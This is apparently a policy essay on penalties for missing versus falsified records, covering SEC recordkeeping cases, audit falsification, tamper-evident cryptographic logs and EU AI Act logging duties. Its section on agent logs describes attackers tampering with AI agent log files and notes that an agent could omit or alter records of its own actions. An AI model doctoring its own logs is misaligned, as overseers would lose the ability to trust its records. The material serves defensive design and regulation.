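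Regulators and the industry disagreed about whether the missing messages had hurt anyone. According to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*, regulators argued that such messages are often impossible to recover and that losing them can impede investigations, while critics replied that firms were paying tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in cases that alleged no direct harm to investors. ICI, which represents investment funds, called the penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

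The SEC now criticizes its own earlier handling of these cases. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, called it "not the way a regulator should act", according to AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*. In April 2026 the SEC said the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and called them a misallocation of its resources.

In fiscal year 2026, the SEC (2026) obtained $343 million in civil penalties for all violations, less than it had imposed for missing messages on that one day in August 2024. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) notes that the agency still brings some cases over compliance rules, such as those on trading data that firms must supply on request. The SEC also ran two sweeps against investment advisers for allegedly filing misleading forms about their businesses. None of WilmerHale's examples involves missing messages.

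The rules may also change. Brokers must keep communications that relate to their "business as such". Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* points out that this phrase has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition. The SEC has labelled two planned recordkeeping proposals "deregulatory". ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that both were on the agenda for October, and that one would clarify or remove "business as such". Neither seems to have come out by early December.

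The present Commission's argument about harm has a weakness. If a firm kept no copy of a conversation, an investigator usually can't find out whether the conversation concealed a fraud, so finding no harm is poor evidence that there was none. The earlier Commission had the same problem, since it couldn't show that any particular missing message would have exposed wrongdoing. Where no second source exists, the harm from a missing record is real but nobody can measure it, and an agency that judges its cases by money returned to victims will tend to ignore it.

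### Audit papers altered after the fact

The best comparison for falsified records is the case of Deloitte's Brazilian arm. The PCAOB (2016), the board that oversees auditors of US-listed companies, found that the firm had knowingly issued false audit reports on the 2010 accounts of a Brazilian airline. Before an inspection in 2012, the partner on that audit told junior staff to alter the working papers to hide what had gone wrong from inspectors. The firm then gave the inspectors the altered papers. When the board opened an investigation, senior leaders helped conceal the alterations, and several partners lied under oath.

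Deloitte Brazil paid $8 million, then the largest penalty the board had imposed. The firm also had to accept an independent monitor, admit some of the violations and stop taking on certain new audits until the monitor approved. The board sanctioned 12 people, including the heads of risk, professional practice and the audit business, and barred or suspended all but one from working for registered audit firms. The inspection programme supplied the first information, but a senior manager on the audit later told investigators that the firm's leaders were obstructing them. He received credit for "extraordinary cooperation".

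KPMG's US firm agreed in 2019 to pay the SEC much more, $50 million, after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised the papers for those audits before the inspections. That sum also covered cheating by employees on training exams.

In May 2024 the SEC accused BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, of failing to follow audit standards in work that went into more than 1,500 client filings. Staff had copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers described planning meetings that had never taken place and approvals that nobody had given. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it as accountants.

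Matthew Brown sent the struggling rocket company Virgin Orbit a fabricated screenshot to persuade it that he could invest $200 million. The screenshot showed a balance of more than $182 million in his company's bank account, which held less than a dollar. The SEC (2026) reports that a court found Brown and his company liable for securities fraud in August 2025. No rule required him to keep the record he falsified, so the case falls under ordinary fraud law, which already covers many invented documents.

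### Why the missing messages cost more

Penalties in the message cases total nearly 290 times Deloitte Brazil's penalty. Much of the difference comes from the number and size of the firms. JPMorgan and the eight groups that settled in September 2022 account for $1.125 billion, almost half the total.

The SEC also deliberately charged large firms more. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* reports six factors that Sanjay Wadhwa, an SEC enforcement official, said the agency considered. Two were the firm's size, measured by revenue and registered professionals, and the number of people and messages involved. The others were self-reporting, cooperation, efforts to comply and the penalties in earlier cases. For a bank as big as Goldman Sachs, $125 million was less than an average day's revenue.

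The law's way of counting violations also helped, because the SEC's maximum applies to each act or omission. A firm that loses thousands of messages can face the maximum thousands of times. At the original $50,000 each, 2,500 missing messages could support a penalty of $125 million. A forger who changes one approval may have committed only one violation, even if that entry is the only one an investigator cares about. Total fines for missing records can therefore be higher even under a schedule that sets a larger penalty for each falsification.

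Missing messages are also easier to prove than forged records. An investigator who finds business texts on a broker's phone and no copies in the firm's archive has most of the evidence she needs, and she doesn't need to know why anyone sent them there. SIFMA complains, according to Gibson Dunn, that this is close to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. To punish Deloitte Brazil, the board had to establish who had ordered the alterations and who knew of them, even though witnesses were lying. That takes longer, so the same staff can bring more cases over missing messages than over forged papers.

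Penalty totals include only the forgeries that regulators detect. If regulators catch only a fraction of altered documents, the totals are a poor measure of how common or harmful forgery is. Informants matter more for detecting forgery than for detecting missing messages. WilmerHale reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in fiscal year 2026, equal to nearly half of the civil penalties it obtained that year.

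Fines are only part of the penalty for forgery, and the dollar totals leave out bans on practising. The 95 message cases were against firms, so the cost fell mainly on shareholders. In Brazil, 11 people lost the right to practise, some permanently, and the firm had to turn away business. An audit partner in mid-career might prefer a large fine to a lifetime ban, especially if his employer would pay the fine.

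So the $2.3 billion doesn't show that regulators consider a missing record worse than a false one. A fairer comparison, which no case in the sweep allowed, would be between a bank admitting it had no messages and the same bank inventing them. If the bank invented messages, the employees responsible would risk prison under section 1519 and the bank would face the higher SEC amounts.

The totals are a problem for the thesis, however. If investigators catch one forgery in five and admitting a gap costs $125 million, the penalty for forging has to reach $625 million to deter it. KPMG paid $50 million and Deloitte Brazil $8 million. A bank that cared only about its own money, and expected a falsification penalty that small, would rather risk forging than admit such a gap. If it didn't forge, that was probably because its employees would have risked prison and the people they had texted still had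 copies of the messages.

Discounts for self-reporting reduce the problem. In the August 2024 settlements, BCLP reports, the three firms that had reported themselves paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million. Differences in firm size make the comparison difficult, since the lowest penalty, $400,000, went to a firm that hadn't reported itself. A clearer example came a month later, when the investment bank Qatalyst Partners reported its own missing messages, cooperated and fixed the problem, and the SEC charged it no penalty. A firm offered those terms has almost no reason to forge the missing records. According to Wadhwa, no factor affected the size of a penalty more than self-reporting.

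### Storage that can't change, or a list of every change

SEC Rule 17a-4, the rule behind many of the message cases, also governs how brokers store electronic records. From 1997, brokers had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). Many firms found this a nuisance because their working systems let people edit records, so they had to keep a second copy for the regulator that couldn't be changed.

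In October 2022 the SEC gave brokers a choice, effective the following January, between continuing to use unalterable storage and using a system that allows changes but keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of them. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also contain enough information to re-create the original record.

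Suppose a manager approved a payment at 14:10 and an employee later changes the recorded time to 14:02, before the transfer. With unalterable storage, the 14:10 entry stays and the employee can only add another. With the audit trail, the record shows 14:02, but an investigator can see who changed it and when, and can restore 14:10. If the change was an honest correction, the trail protects the employee by showing that he made it openly.

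Unalterable storage is hard to tamper with but inconvenient, so firms are tempted to copy records into it late or incompletely. The audit trail fits into software people already use, but it is only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. An administrator who could edit both the record and the trail could make 14:02 look original. An investigator therefore needs to know who can change the record and who can change the trail.

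Under the rule, an outside company that stores a broker's records may also have to promise the SEC access to them, which lets the regulator get the evidence if the broker won't cooperate. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* asks the SEC to abolish this promise for third parties such as cloud providers, narrow the range of messages that firms must keep, and create safe harbours for firms that try to comply. Narrower duties might reduce accidental gaps, but abolishing the promise would do more to weaken protection against tampering, because access through an outsider is valuable when the broker is hiding something.

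The bankers' WhatsApp messages never reached the firms' systems, so neither form of storage would have kept them, and a firm with flawless unalterable storage could still have owed $125 million.

### Did the penalties change anyone's behaviour?

There is little evidence either way. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the sweep boosted firms' efforts to comply, despite Atkins's criticism. That is plausible, since a compliance officer who has read about 95 settlements can easily get money for message-archiving software. But more effort doesn't necessarily mean fewer missing messages, and nobody seems to have published counts of the business texts employees sent from private phones before and after the penalties.

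The cases are a poor substitute for such a count. A later wave of settlements brought in only $63.1 million, according to AltsWire, but smaller firms or a change in the agency's priorities could explain that as easily as better behaviour. Much of the conduct in those settlements also predated the first big penalties, so the penalties couldn't have deterred it. In the falsification cases, KPMG and BF Borgers altered or invented papers while investigators were still working on the Deloitte Brazil affair or within a few years of its becoming public, but these two cases don't show whether other firms were deterred.

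Better evidence comes from trucking, where falsification became easier to detect. Since December 2017, most long-haul trucks in the United States have had to carry an electronic device that records driving time from the engine and keeps the original whenever someone edits an entry. Paper logs had been easy to falsify. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) compared carriers before and after the mandate and found that drivers broke the limits on hours less often, particularly at small carriers, which had rarely used such devices before. But crashes did not fall, and drivers at small carriers sped and drove unsafely in other ways more often, probably to cover the same distance now that they could no longer hide extra hours.

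## Can a cryptographic log show that a record was altered?

Keeping the original entries, as the devices in American trucks do, helps only if nobody can edit them, but a payment operator usually owns the machines that hold its log. Since the 1990s cryptographers have designed append-only logs, in which even the owner can't change or remove an entry without being detected. These designs protect against many kinds of falsification, but they can't establish whether an entry was true when someone wrote it.

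### A chain of four entries

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from any piece of data. A common formula, SHA-256, turns a single letter or a whole archive into 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different input that produces a given hash.

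In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the log of the $4 million payment has four entries. The hashes here are invented and only four characters long.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes the payment | None | 3f1a |
| 2 | Fraud check flags the account | 3f1a | 9c40 |
| 3 | Transfer goes out | 9c40 | 77be |
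| 4 | Manager approves the payment | 77be | e205 |

An employee changes entry two so that the fraud check clears the account. The new hash of entry two is 1d88, but entry three still contains the old hash, 9c40, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. If he deletes entry two instead, the hash in entry three still won't match the entry before it, which is now entry one, with the hash 3f1a.

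But the employee can repair the break. He writes 1d88 into entry three, which changes that entry's hash to 52f3. Then he writes 52f3 into entry four, whose hash becomes b61c. The chain is consistent again, and nothing in the file shows that it was altered. By Sharif's estimates, preparing and hashing an entry takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that speed the employee could rebuild a day's log of 10,000 entries in about a second and a year's in less than seven minutes.

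He can't change a copy of the last hash that somebody else holds. If the investigator received e205 on the day of the payment, she will see that b61c doesn't match it. That short hash lets her detect a change to any entry before it. The chain can't reveal changes made by its owner unless someone outside the company holds such a copy.

### Three ways to stop the owner from rebuilding it

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described forward-secure keys for logs in 1997. The logging machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted party elsewhere has a copy. The machine uses the key to compute a tag for the first entry, which nobody could compute without the key. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash, erases the old one, and uses the new one for the next entry. Someone who breaks in after entry four finds only the key for entry five. He can't reverse the hash to get the earlier keys, so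 he can't make a valid tag for an altered entry two. The trusted party can check every tag by recomputing it, starting from the first key.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries. Neither method protects entries written after the break-in, when the intruder controls the machine. Both protect much better against an intruder than against the owner, who could have copied the first key before the machine erased it.

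Outside timestamps can also expose changes made by the log's own operator. The operator sends its latest hash to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time and returns it. The authority never sees the log. If it signed the hash e205 at 14:11 on the day of the payment, the operator can't get a signature with that time for a different hash, b61c, a month later.

A timestamping authority signs whatever it receives, so an operator could have two versions stamped when the work is done and choose between them later. But the operator would have to write the false version before knowing whether anyone would ask for the record. The Los Angeles inspectors and Deloitte Brazil's auditors altered their records only after a lawsuit or an inspection had made them important, and timestamps made at the time of the original work would have exposed the changes.

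Independent witnesses make even the prepared forgery difficult. A witness receives each new hash, checks that the log behind it extends the version it last signed, and refuses to sign if it doesn't. If readers accept only hashes that several witnesses have signed, the operator can maintain only one history unless it corrupts enough witnesses. With a plain chain, a witness would need every new entry to make this check, but a different arrangement of the hashes lets it do so with much less data.

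### Trees, and the public log of website certificates

That arrangement is called a Merkle tree. For the four entries above, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results for entries one and two together, and does the same for three and four. It then hashes those two joint hashes together to get the root. To prove that entry two is in the log, the operator provides the entry, the hash of entry one and the joint hash of three and four. The reader combines them and checks that the result matches the root. She needs two hashes for a log of four entries and only 26 for a log of 65 million.

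A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose a log grows to six entries, and a witness has kept the root of the first four. The operator sends the joint hash of entries five and six. The witness hashes it together with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. If someone had edited entry two, the operator couldn't find any hash that would combine with the old root to give the new one.

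Browsers rely on such trees in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached, say, a bank's real site. If the company that issues certificates gives one to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains that browsers enforcing the system accept only certificates with signed receipts from enough approved logs. The bank can watch those logs for certificates it never requested. Each log's operator regularly signs a statement of the tree's size and root. Outside monitors download the certificates, recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. Two different signed roots for the same size prove that the operator altered the log or kept two versions of it.

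The receipts also help to expose omissions. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, anyone with a receipt can later ask for proof that the entry is in the log. Failure to supply that proof is evidence that the log isn't working properly. If the payment operator issued receipts too, an outside firm that ran the fraud check could use the receipt for its warning to show that the operator had later left the warning out.

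A receipt is a promise to add an entry soon, so the entry can be missing for a while without anyone breaking a rule. Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit that issues certificates, describes a newer log design that removes this delay. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets logs of the new type specify a delay of at most one minute.

### Which falsifications become provable

The most serious gap is that a cryptographic log can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If an employee logs an approval at 14:01 that nobody gave, and the transfer goes out at 14:03, the hashes will still verify because the entry was never altered. An operator that knows it can't rewrite old entries has more reason to falsify new ones.

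Hashes also can't reveal a payment that bypassed the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could let outsiders verify which version of the recording software was running, which would make such a bypass harder. They haven't built it, and they accept that someone could still compromise the hardware's key.

Entries at the end of a log are especially easy to remove without detection. If an employee removes entry four, the manager's late approval, the first three entries still form an unbroken chain. Under Sharif's format, each session should end with an entry that states the number of entries, but an agent that crashes can't write one, so monitoring software adds a substitute. An operator could therefore cut off the damaging entries and blame a crash. To disprove that, the investigator would need a later hash or a receipt from someone outside.

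An operator could also show one version of the log to the regulator and another to the supplier. Each version would be consistent and have a valid root. The regulator and supplier would discover the difference only if they compared roots, which is one of the jobs witnesses do for them.

| What someone did | Can an investigator prove it from the hashes? |
|---|---|
| Changed an approval time after an outsider received the hash | Yes |
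| Removed two fraud warnings and renumbered the rest, after an outsider received the hash | Yes |
| Wrote an approval months later and backdated it | Yes, if outsiders hold hashes from the claimed date |
| Changed an entry before any outsider received the hash | No |
| Wrote a false approval on the day | No |
| Set the recorder to skip failed checks | No, unless the log also records the setting |
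| Removed the last entries | Only with a later hash or a receipt |
| Gave two readers different versions | Yes, once they compare signed roots |

An outside hash can also prove that a missing log once existed. If a manager wipes the whole log, the hash can't restore it, but he can no longer claim that nobody switched logging on, although he can still blame a broken disk.

The economic argument that better detection allows smaller fines for forgery therefore applies to only some of these cases. A regulator could reduce the fine for rewriting an old entry that witnesses have covered, but would have no such reason to reduce the fine for a false approval written on the day, which is no easier to catch than before.

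### Agent logs in 2026

Most agents lack this protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and three similar systems. It found that most such agents keep a plain log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. In the paper's tests, an attacker who could only send the agent messages tampered with the log files of three of the four systems.

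In September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues described a stronger design they had built, the Agent Flight Recorder. It links events in a hash chain, groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree, and publishes a hash for each batch on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent machines hold and no single party can easily rewrite. To test it, they tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events in four ways, each at ten positions.

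| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second version from some point on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The detection rate was 90% because the chain missed one position in ten, the last event in the log. No later event contained that event's hash. Random tampering would almost never hit the last event, but someone who wanted to avoid detection could choose it every time.

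The last row is the most relevant to a dishonest operator. An employee who changes entry two and recomputes everything after it creates a second version of the log from that point on. Chains and trees on the operator's own machines never detected this change, while a hash on the blockchain always did. The system raised no false alarms, but a simulation is little evidence of how often failing disks would cause them in practice.

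This kind of protection takes little time, storage or money. The full system took about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation each transaction needed on a test network. Using assumed fees, they estimated that publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

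The operator can still rewrite events before publishing their hash to the blockchain. If the system logs one event a second and publishes a hash every 100 events, the operator has up to 100 seconds to do so. Publishing every ten events reduces the window to ten seconds and raises the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. Ten seconds is too short for a manager to alter entries by hand, but software could still do it automatically. An operator could also publish late on purpose, so somebody has to watch for delays.

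Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a blockchain is worth its cost mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral third party in advance. If they have, a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. A law on agent logs could name acceptable witnesses from the start, which would remove most of the need for a blockchain.

In August 2026, before the first version of the proposed format lapsed, Sharif replaced it with a revision that runs until February 2027. It remains an individual's proposal, not an agreed standard. The revision fixes a serious weakness in the original, which let an operator comply even if it recorded its permission for a payment after the money had gone. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the operator must now log the decision before any action that moves money. But the operator also labels each entry as written "before" or "after",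 so the label proves little without an outside timestamp. The draft makes timestamps optional and recommends them only for its upper levels of security.

The revision also recommends that, at most levels, something other than the agent write the log, because an agent could omit or alter records of its own actions. In the revised sample, a separate gateway records the 500-pound payment. But the gateway's address belongs to the same company as the agent's, and the sample has no signatures or outside timestamps, so that company could rebuild all six entries in less than a millisecond. Sharif's implementation notes describe a better arrangement, in which a compliance team or an outside auditor keeps a second, append-only copy and compares the two every hour or day. An outside auditor would be safer, since a compliance team works for the company.

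Tombstones, the markers that replace entries erased under privacy law, are another weak point. Erasing an entry changes its hash, which would normally break the chain, so the tombstone carries the original hash and software that checks the log accepts the mismatch. But the next entry is still linked to the original entry, so the chain doesn't protect the reason or date of deletion stated in the tombstone. Someone could change "deleted by mistake" to "deleted under privacy law" without causing a new break. Adding a new entry at the end of the log for every deletion would solve this.

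Sharif estimates that hashing and signing an entry takes about two milliseconds and getting an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the draft recommends timestamping entries in batches. An agent that writes 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. The draft includes no test of how well the format detects tampering.

Other drafts separate the log further from the company it concerns. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, argues that an operator can alter any log it controls, and proposes that an independent party keep the evidence. In AGTP-LOG, another IETF draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own trail. The draft leaves the role of witnesses to a later version, which is a large omission because separating the log from the agent doesn't stop a dishonest platform from falsifying the log.

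### One wrong bit

Browser makers penalize companies whose Certificate Transparency logs fail by no longer relying on those logs, even when the failure was probably an accident.

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. The service had downloaded the first 65,569,149 certificates and computed a root that didn't match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash wasn't in the tree. DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the root. Ayer then computed the correct hash and flipped each of its bits in turn, and one of the flips produced the hash in the tree.

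A forger hiding a certificate would be unlikely to leave a hash with a single wrong bit. Ayer told the system's mailing list that the most likely cause was a cosmic ray or similar hardware error. But DigiCert couldn't repair Yeti because the error had reached the signed root. It would have had to find a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which nobody can do, or sign a second root for a tree of the same size, which is what a forger would do. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, had survived an error because its signed root was right and only the entries it served to readers were wrong.

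Google Chrome says it can't distinguish deliberate violations from accidental ones, so it treats serious ones as having the "highest possible severity" and retires the log. It is much more tolerant of downtime. According to a 2025 presentation published by transparency.dev, Chrome asks logs to be available 99% of the time, which allows more than three days offline a year. But it asks them to be correct 100% of the time, and a single wrong bit can end a log's use.

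Such strictness is tolerable because the penalty is light. DigiCert lost one log and paid no fine. Websites kept working because each certificate has receipts from at least two logs and browsers still count old receipts from a retired log. In *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced the same treatment for another DigiCert log after "unrecoverable errors", and most site owners had to do nothing. Let's Encrypt points out that retirement still disrupts the companies involved and leaves fewer logs for everyone to rely on.

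A payment operator would be in a much worse position, because it may have only one log and the added penalty for falsification in the earlier example was $16 million. Sharif's draft requires anyone checking a log to flag every broken link as tampering, although it lists crashes and corrupted storage among the possible causes. A penalty schedule that copied this rule would penalize operators for falsification when a faulty memory chip broke the link. An operator can reduce this risk by computing each hash on two machines before signing anything and by keeping a second copy of the entries.

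### What Ethereum charges for a contradiction

The Ethereum blockchain penalizes validators for missing votes, and more heavily for signing contradictory ones. Validators are people or firms that deposit at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and run machines that vote on which new blocks to accept. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* on Ethereum's official site, a validator that is offline misses its payments and pays a small penalty for the votes it misses. A validator that signs two contradictory votes loses part of its deposit and its place in the network, a punishment called "slashing".

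A slashed validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.0078 ETH out of 32, according to Rated, a firm that publishes data on validators. It then has to wait about 36 days to leave, while the network charges it for missed votes as if it were offline. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* (2026) puts those charges at about 0.05 ETH.

The network applies the correlation penalty halfway through the wait, based on how many other validators it slashed in the 18 days before and after it slashed this one. The penalty is the validator's balance multiplied by three times the slashed share of all deposits, up to the whole balance. Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* calculates that a single offender with 32 ETH loses only 0.00009 ETH this way. If validators with 10% of all deposits offend together, each loses another 30% of its balance.

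| Share of deposits involved | Cost to each validator of contradictory votes | Cost of 36 days offline |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 0.06 ETH | 0.05 ETH |
| 1% | 1 ETH | 0.05 ETH |
| 10% | 9.7 ETH | 0.05 ETH |
| One-third | 32 ETH | 0.05 ETH |
| More than one-third | 32 ETH | More than 0.05 ETH, growing with time |

For one validator acting alone, a contradiction costs little more than being offline for the same 36 days. An ordinary fault, such as a machine being down for a day, costs only about 0.0014 ETH, roughly a fortieth as much as a contradiction, and the validator keeps its place. The gap becomes much larger when many validators are involved.

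eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, explains that a one-off event poses little threat to the network, while a mass event might be an attempt to make it accept two conflicting histories. An attack of that kind needs validators with at least a third of the deposits, the same threshold at which liars defeat other systems of this type. A third is also the point at which the penalty reaches the whole deposit. Absence becomes dangerous on a similar scale. If more than a third of the network is offline, it can no longer finalise new blocks, and the penalty for being offline starts to grow with time until it recovers.

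The correlation penalty is also a rough test of intent. Chorus One attributes slashing mainly to misconfigured machines, for example when an owner accidentally runs the same validator twice. Separate owners are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same month, whereas attackers have to act together. But a bug in widely used software could also make thousands of honest validators contradict themselves at once.

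Until an upgrade in May 2025, the immediate penalty was 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH for an ordinary validator. The upgrade allowed validators to hold up to 2,048 ETH, and at the old rate one of that size could have lost 64 ETH through a single mistake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* considered several gentler formulas, including one that would have charged such a validator about 9.5 ETH. The developers chose a rate that charges it 0.5 ETH. They could be lenient because contradictory votes are easy to prove. Anyone can present the two signatures, and the validator can't plausibly deny them. A missed vote, by contrast, may be the fault of the validator or of its internet connection.

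A rule for agent logs could use this kind of proof. If the operator had to sign every root it gave to an outsider, two different signed roots for a log of the same size would prove that the operator had contradicted itself, even before anyone determined which version was true. Ethereum's correlation penalty would be a poor model for the rule, because a lone validator can do Ethereum almost no harm, while one operator can hide a $4 million loss with a single forged log.

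## What do AI laws charge for missing and for falsified records?

Ethereum's developers chose to penalize a contradictory vote more heavily than a missed one. Lawmakers writing rules for AI haven't penalized falsified records more heavily than missing ones. The EU's AI Act sets a lower maximum fine for giving an authority false information than for failing to keep a required log. California and New York set the same maximum for a false statement as for a missing report, so a heavier penalty for forgery has to come mostly from general criminal law.

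### Who has to keep a log in Europe

The AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Paying suppliers isn't a listed purpose, so the payment operator in the earlier examples could keep no log, lose $4 million, and still not violate the Act.

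The main duty in the European Commission's *Article 12* is that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Under the full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must help people spot when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and it must let the provider (the company that developed the system) and the deployer (the business that uses it) monitor how it works. Providers decide which events serve those purposes. The Act sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

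*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

None of these articles requires a tamper-evident log. A plain file that any administrator can edit would seem to satisfy them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation by outsiders, but that doesn't cover an operator editing its own log. A technical standard could add tamper evidence, but the European standard on logging was still unfinished in mid-2026, and companies would be free not to follow it.

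### A later start

The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI in machinery will get its own version of the rules under separate legislation, also by August 2028.

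Even then, many systems will be exempt. The Act will cover a system already on the market before its start date only once somebody significantly changes the system's design. The exemption extends to every unit of the same type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling that model without adding a log. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. For AI agents, the length of the exemption will depend on whether replacing the underlying language model, which companies do often, counts as a significant change.

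### The lower cap for misleading an authority

Under Article 99 of the Act, a deployer that breaks its duties, including the duty to keep logs, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers face the same cap because Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes them responsible for meeting the technical requirements, including logging. Anyone who gives an authority "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request faces a lower cap of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and mid-sized companies, each cap is the lower of the two figures instead of the higher.

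| Annual turnover | Most a company can owe for having no log | Most it can owe for a misleading reply |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million (a small company) | €0.6 million | €0.2 million |
| €400 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €100 million |

So the maximum fine for having no log is two to three times the maximum for lying about what the log contained. Taken alone, this schedule is the reverse of the thesis that falsifying an audit trail should cost more than lacking one.

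The lower tier covers any incorrect answer, so a company whose log has a faulty clock faces the same cap as one that rewrote the times on purpose. Authorities must consider intent when they set the fine, so a forger might well pay close to the €7.5 million while a careless company without a log pays far less than €15 million. The tier also applies only to replies to an authority's request, so it doesn't cover an operator that shows a false log to a customer or a supplier.

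### Can an altered log lead to both fines?

Suppose an operator with €400 million in turnover uses an agent to screen job applicants, and the logging duties are in force. An employee deletes the entries showing that nobody reviewed the agent's rejections. An authority then asks for the log and receives it without those entries.

That is a misleading reply, for which the fine is capped at €7.5 million. But the operator also had a duty to keep the log that the system generated. If the employee edited the only copy, the operator no longer has the original, and the authority can argue that the operator broke this duty. The two caps together come to €22.5 million. The EU's data protection regulation limits the total fine for linked breaches to the cap for the gravest one, but the AI Act has no equivalent clause. Fines must still be proportionate, and the operator would argue that it should pay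 only once for one deception.

If the employee edited a copy and left the original in a backup, the argument gets weaker, because the operator did keep its log. Its maximum fine could then be half that of a company with no log at all. American courts faced a similar problem with Rule 37(e) when the original of a forged record survived. The authority could also argue that handing over a doctored log breaches the duty to cooperate with it, which Article 26 imposes on deployers. The operator would answer that lawmakers wrote a specific provision for misleading replies, with a lower cap. No court has had to decide between these arguments, because the duty to keep logs hasn't taken effect.

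The choice determines whether even the maximum fines would deter this operator. Suppose an honest log would expose it to €4 million in claims from rejected applicants, and the detection rates are the same as before, 90% for a missing log and 20% for a forged one.

| What the operator does | Fine if caught | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the honest log | None | €4 million |
| Has no log | €15 million | €13.5 million |
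| Forges, and pays only for the misleading reply | €7.5 million | €2.3 million |
| Forges, and pays only for not keeping the log | €15 million | €3.8 million |
| Forges, and pays both fines | €22.5 million | €5.3 million |

Forging records is the cheapest choice unless the authority can impose both fines. If it can impose only the lower fine, investigators would have to catch about 35% of forgeries to make honesty cheaper.

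An operator that loses a log to a disk failure may also consider inventing one. If the invention has the same one-in-five chance of discovery and would then draw both maximum fines, admitting the gap is cheaper on average only if the fine for it is below €4.5 million. If the authority can impose only the lower fine for the invention, that threshold drops to €1.5 million. National authorities can keep fines for accidental gaps that low, and they would do well to announce this in advance.

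### Silence and lies to the AI Office

The July amendments also give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a frontier developer's coding agent. The Office also covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A business that buys a frontier developer's agent still answers to its national authority.

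The European Union regulation gives the AI Office two ways to ask for information. A company doesn't have to reply to a "simple request", but if it does, it must tell the truth. If the AI Office issues a formal decision, the company must reply.

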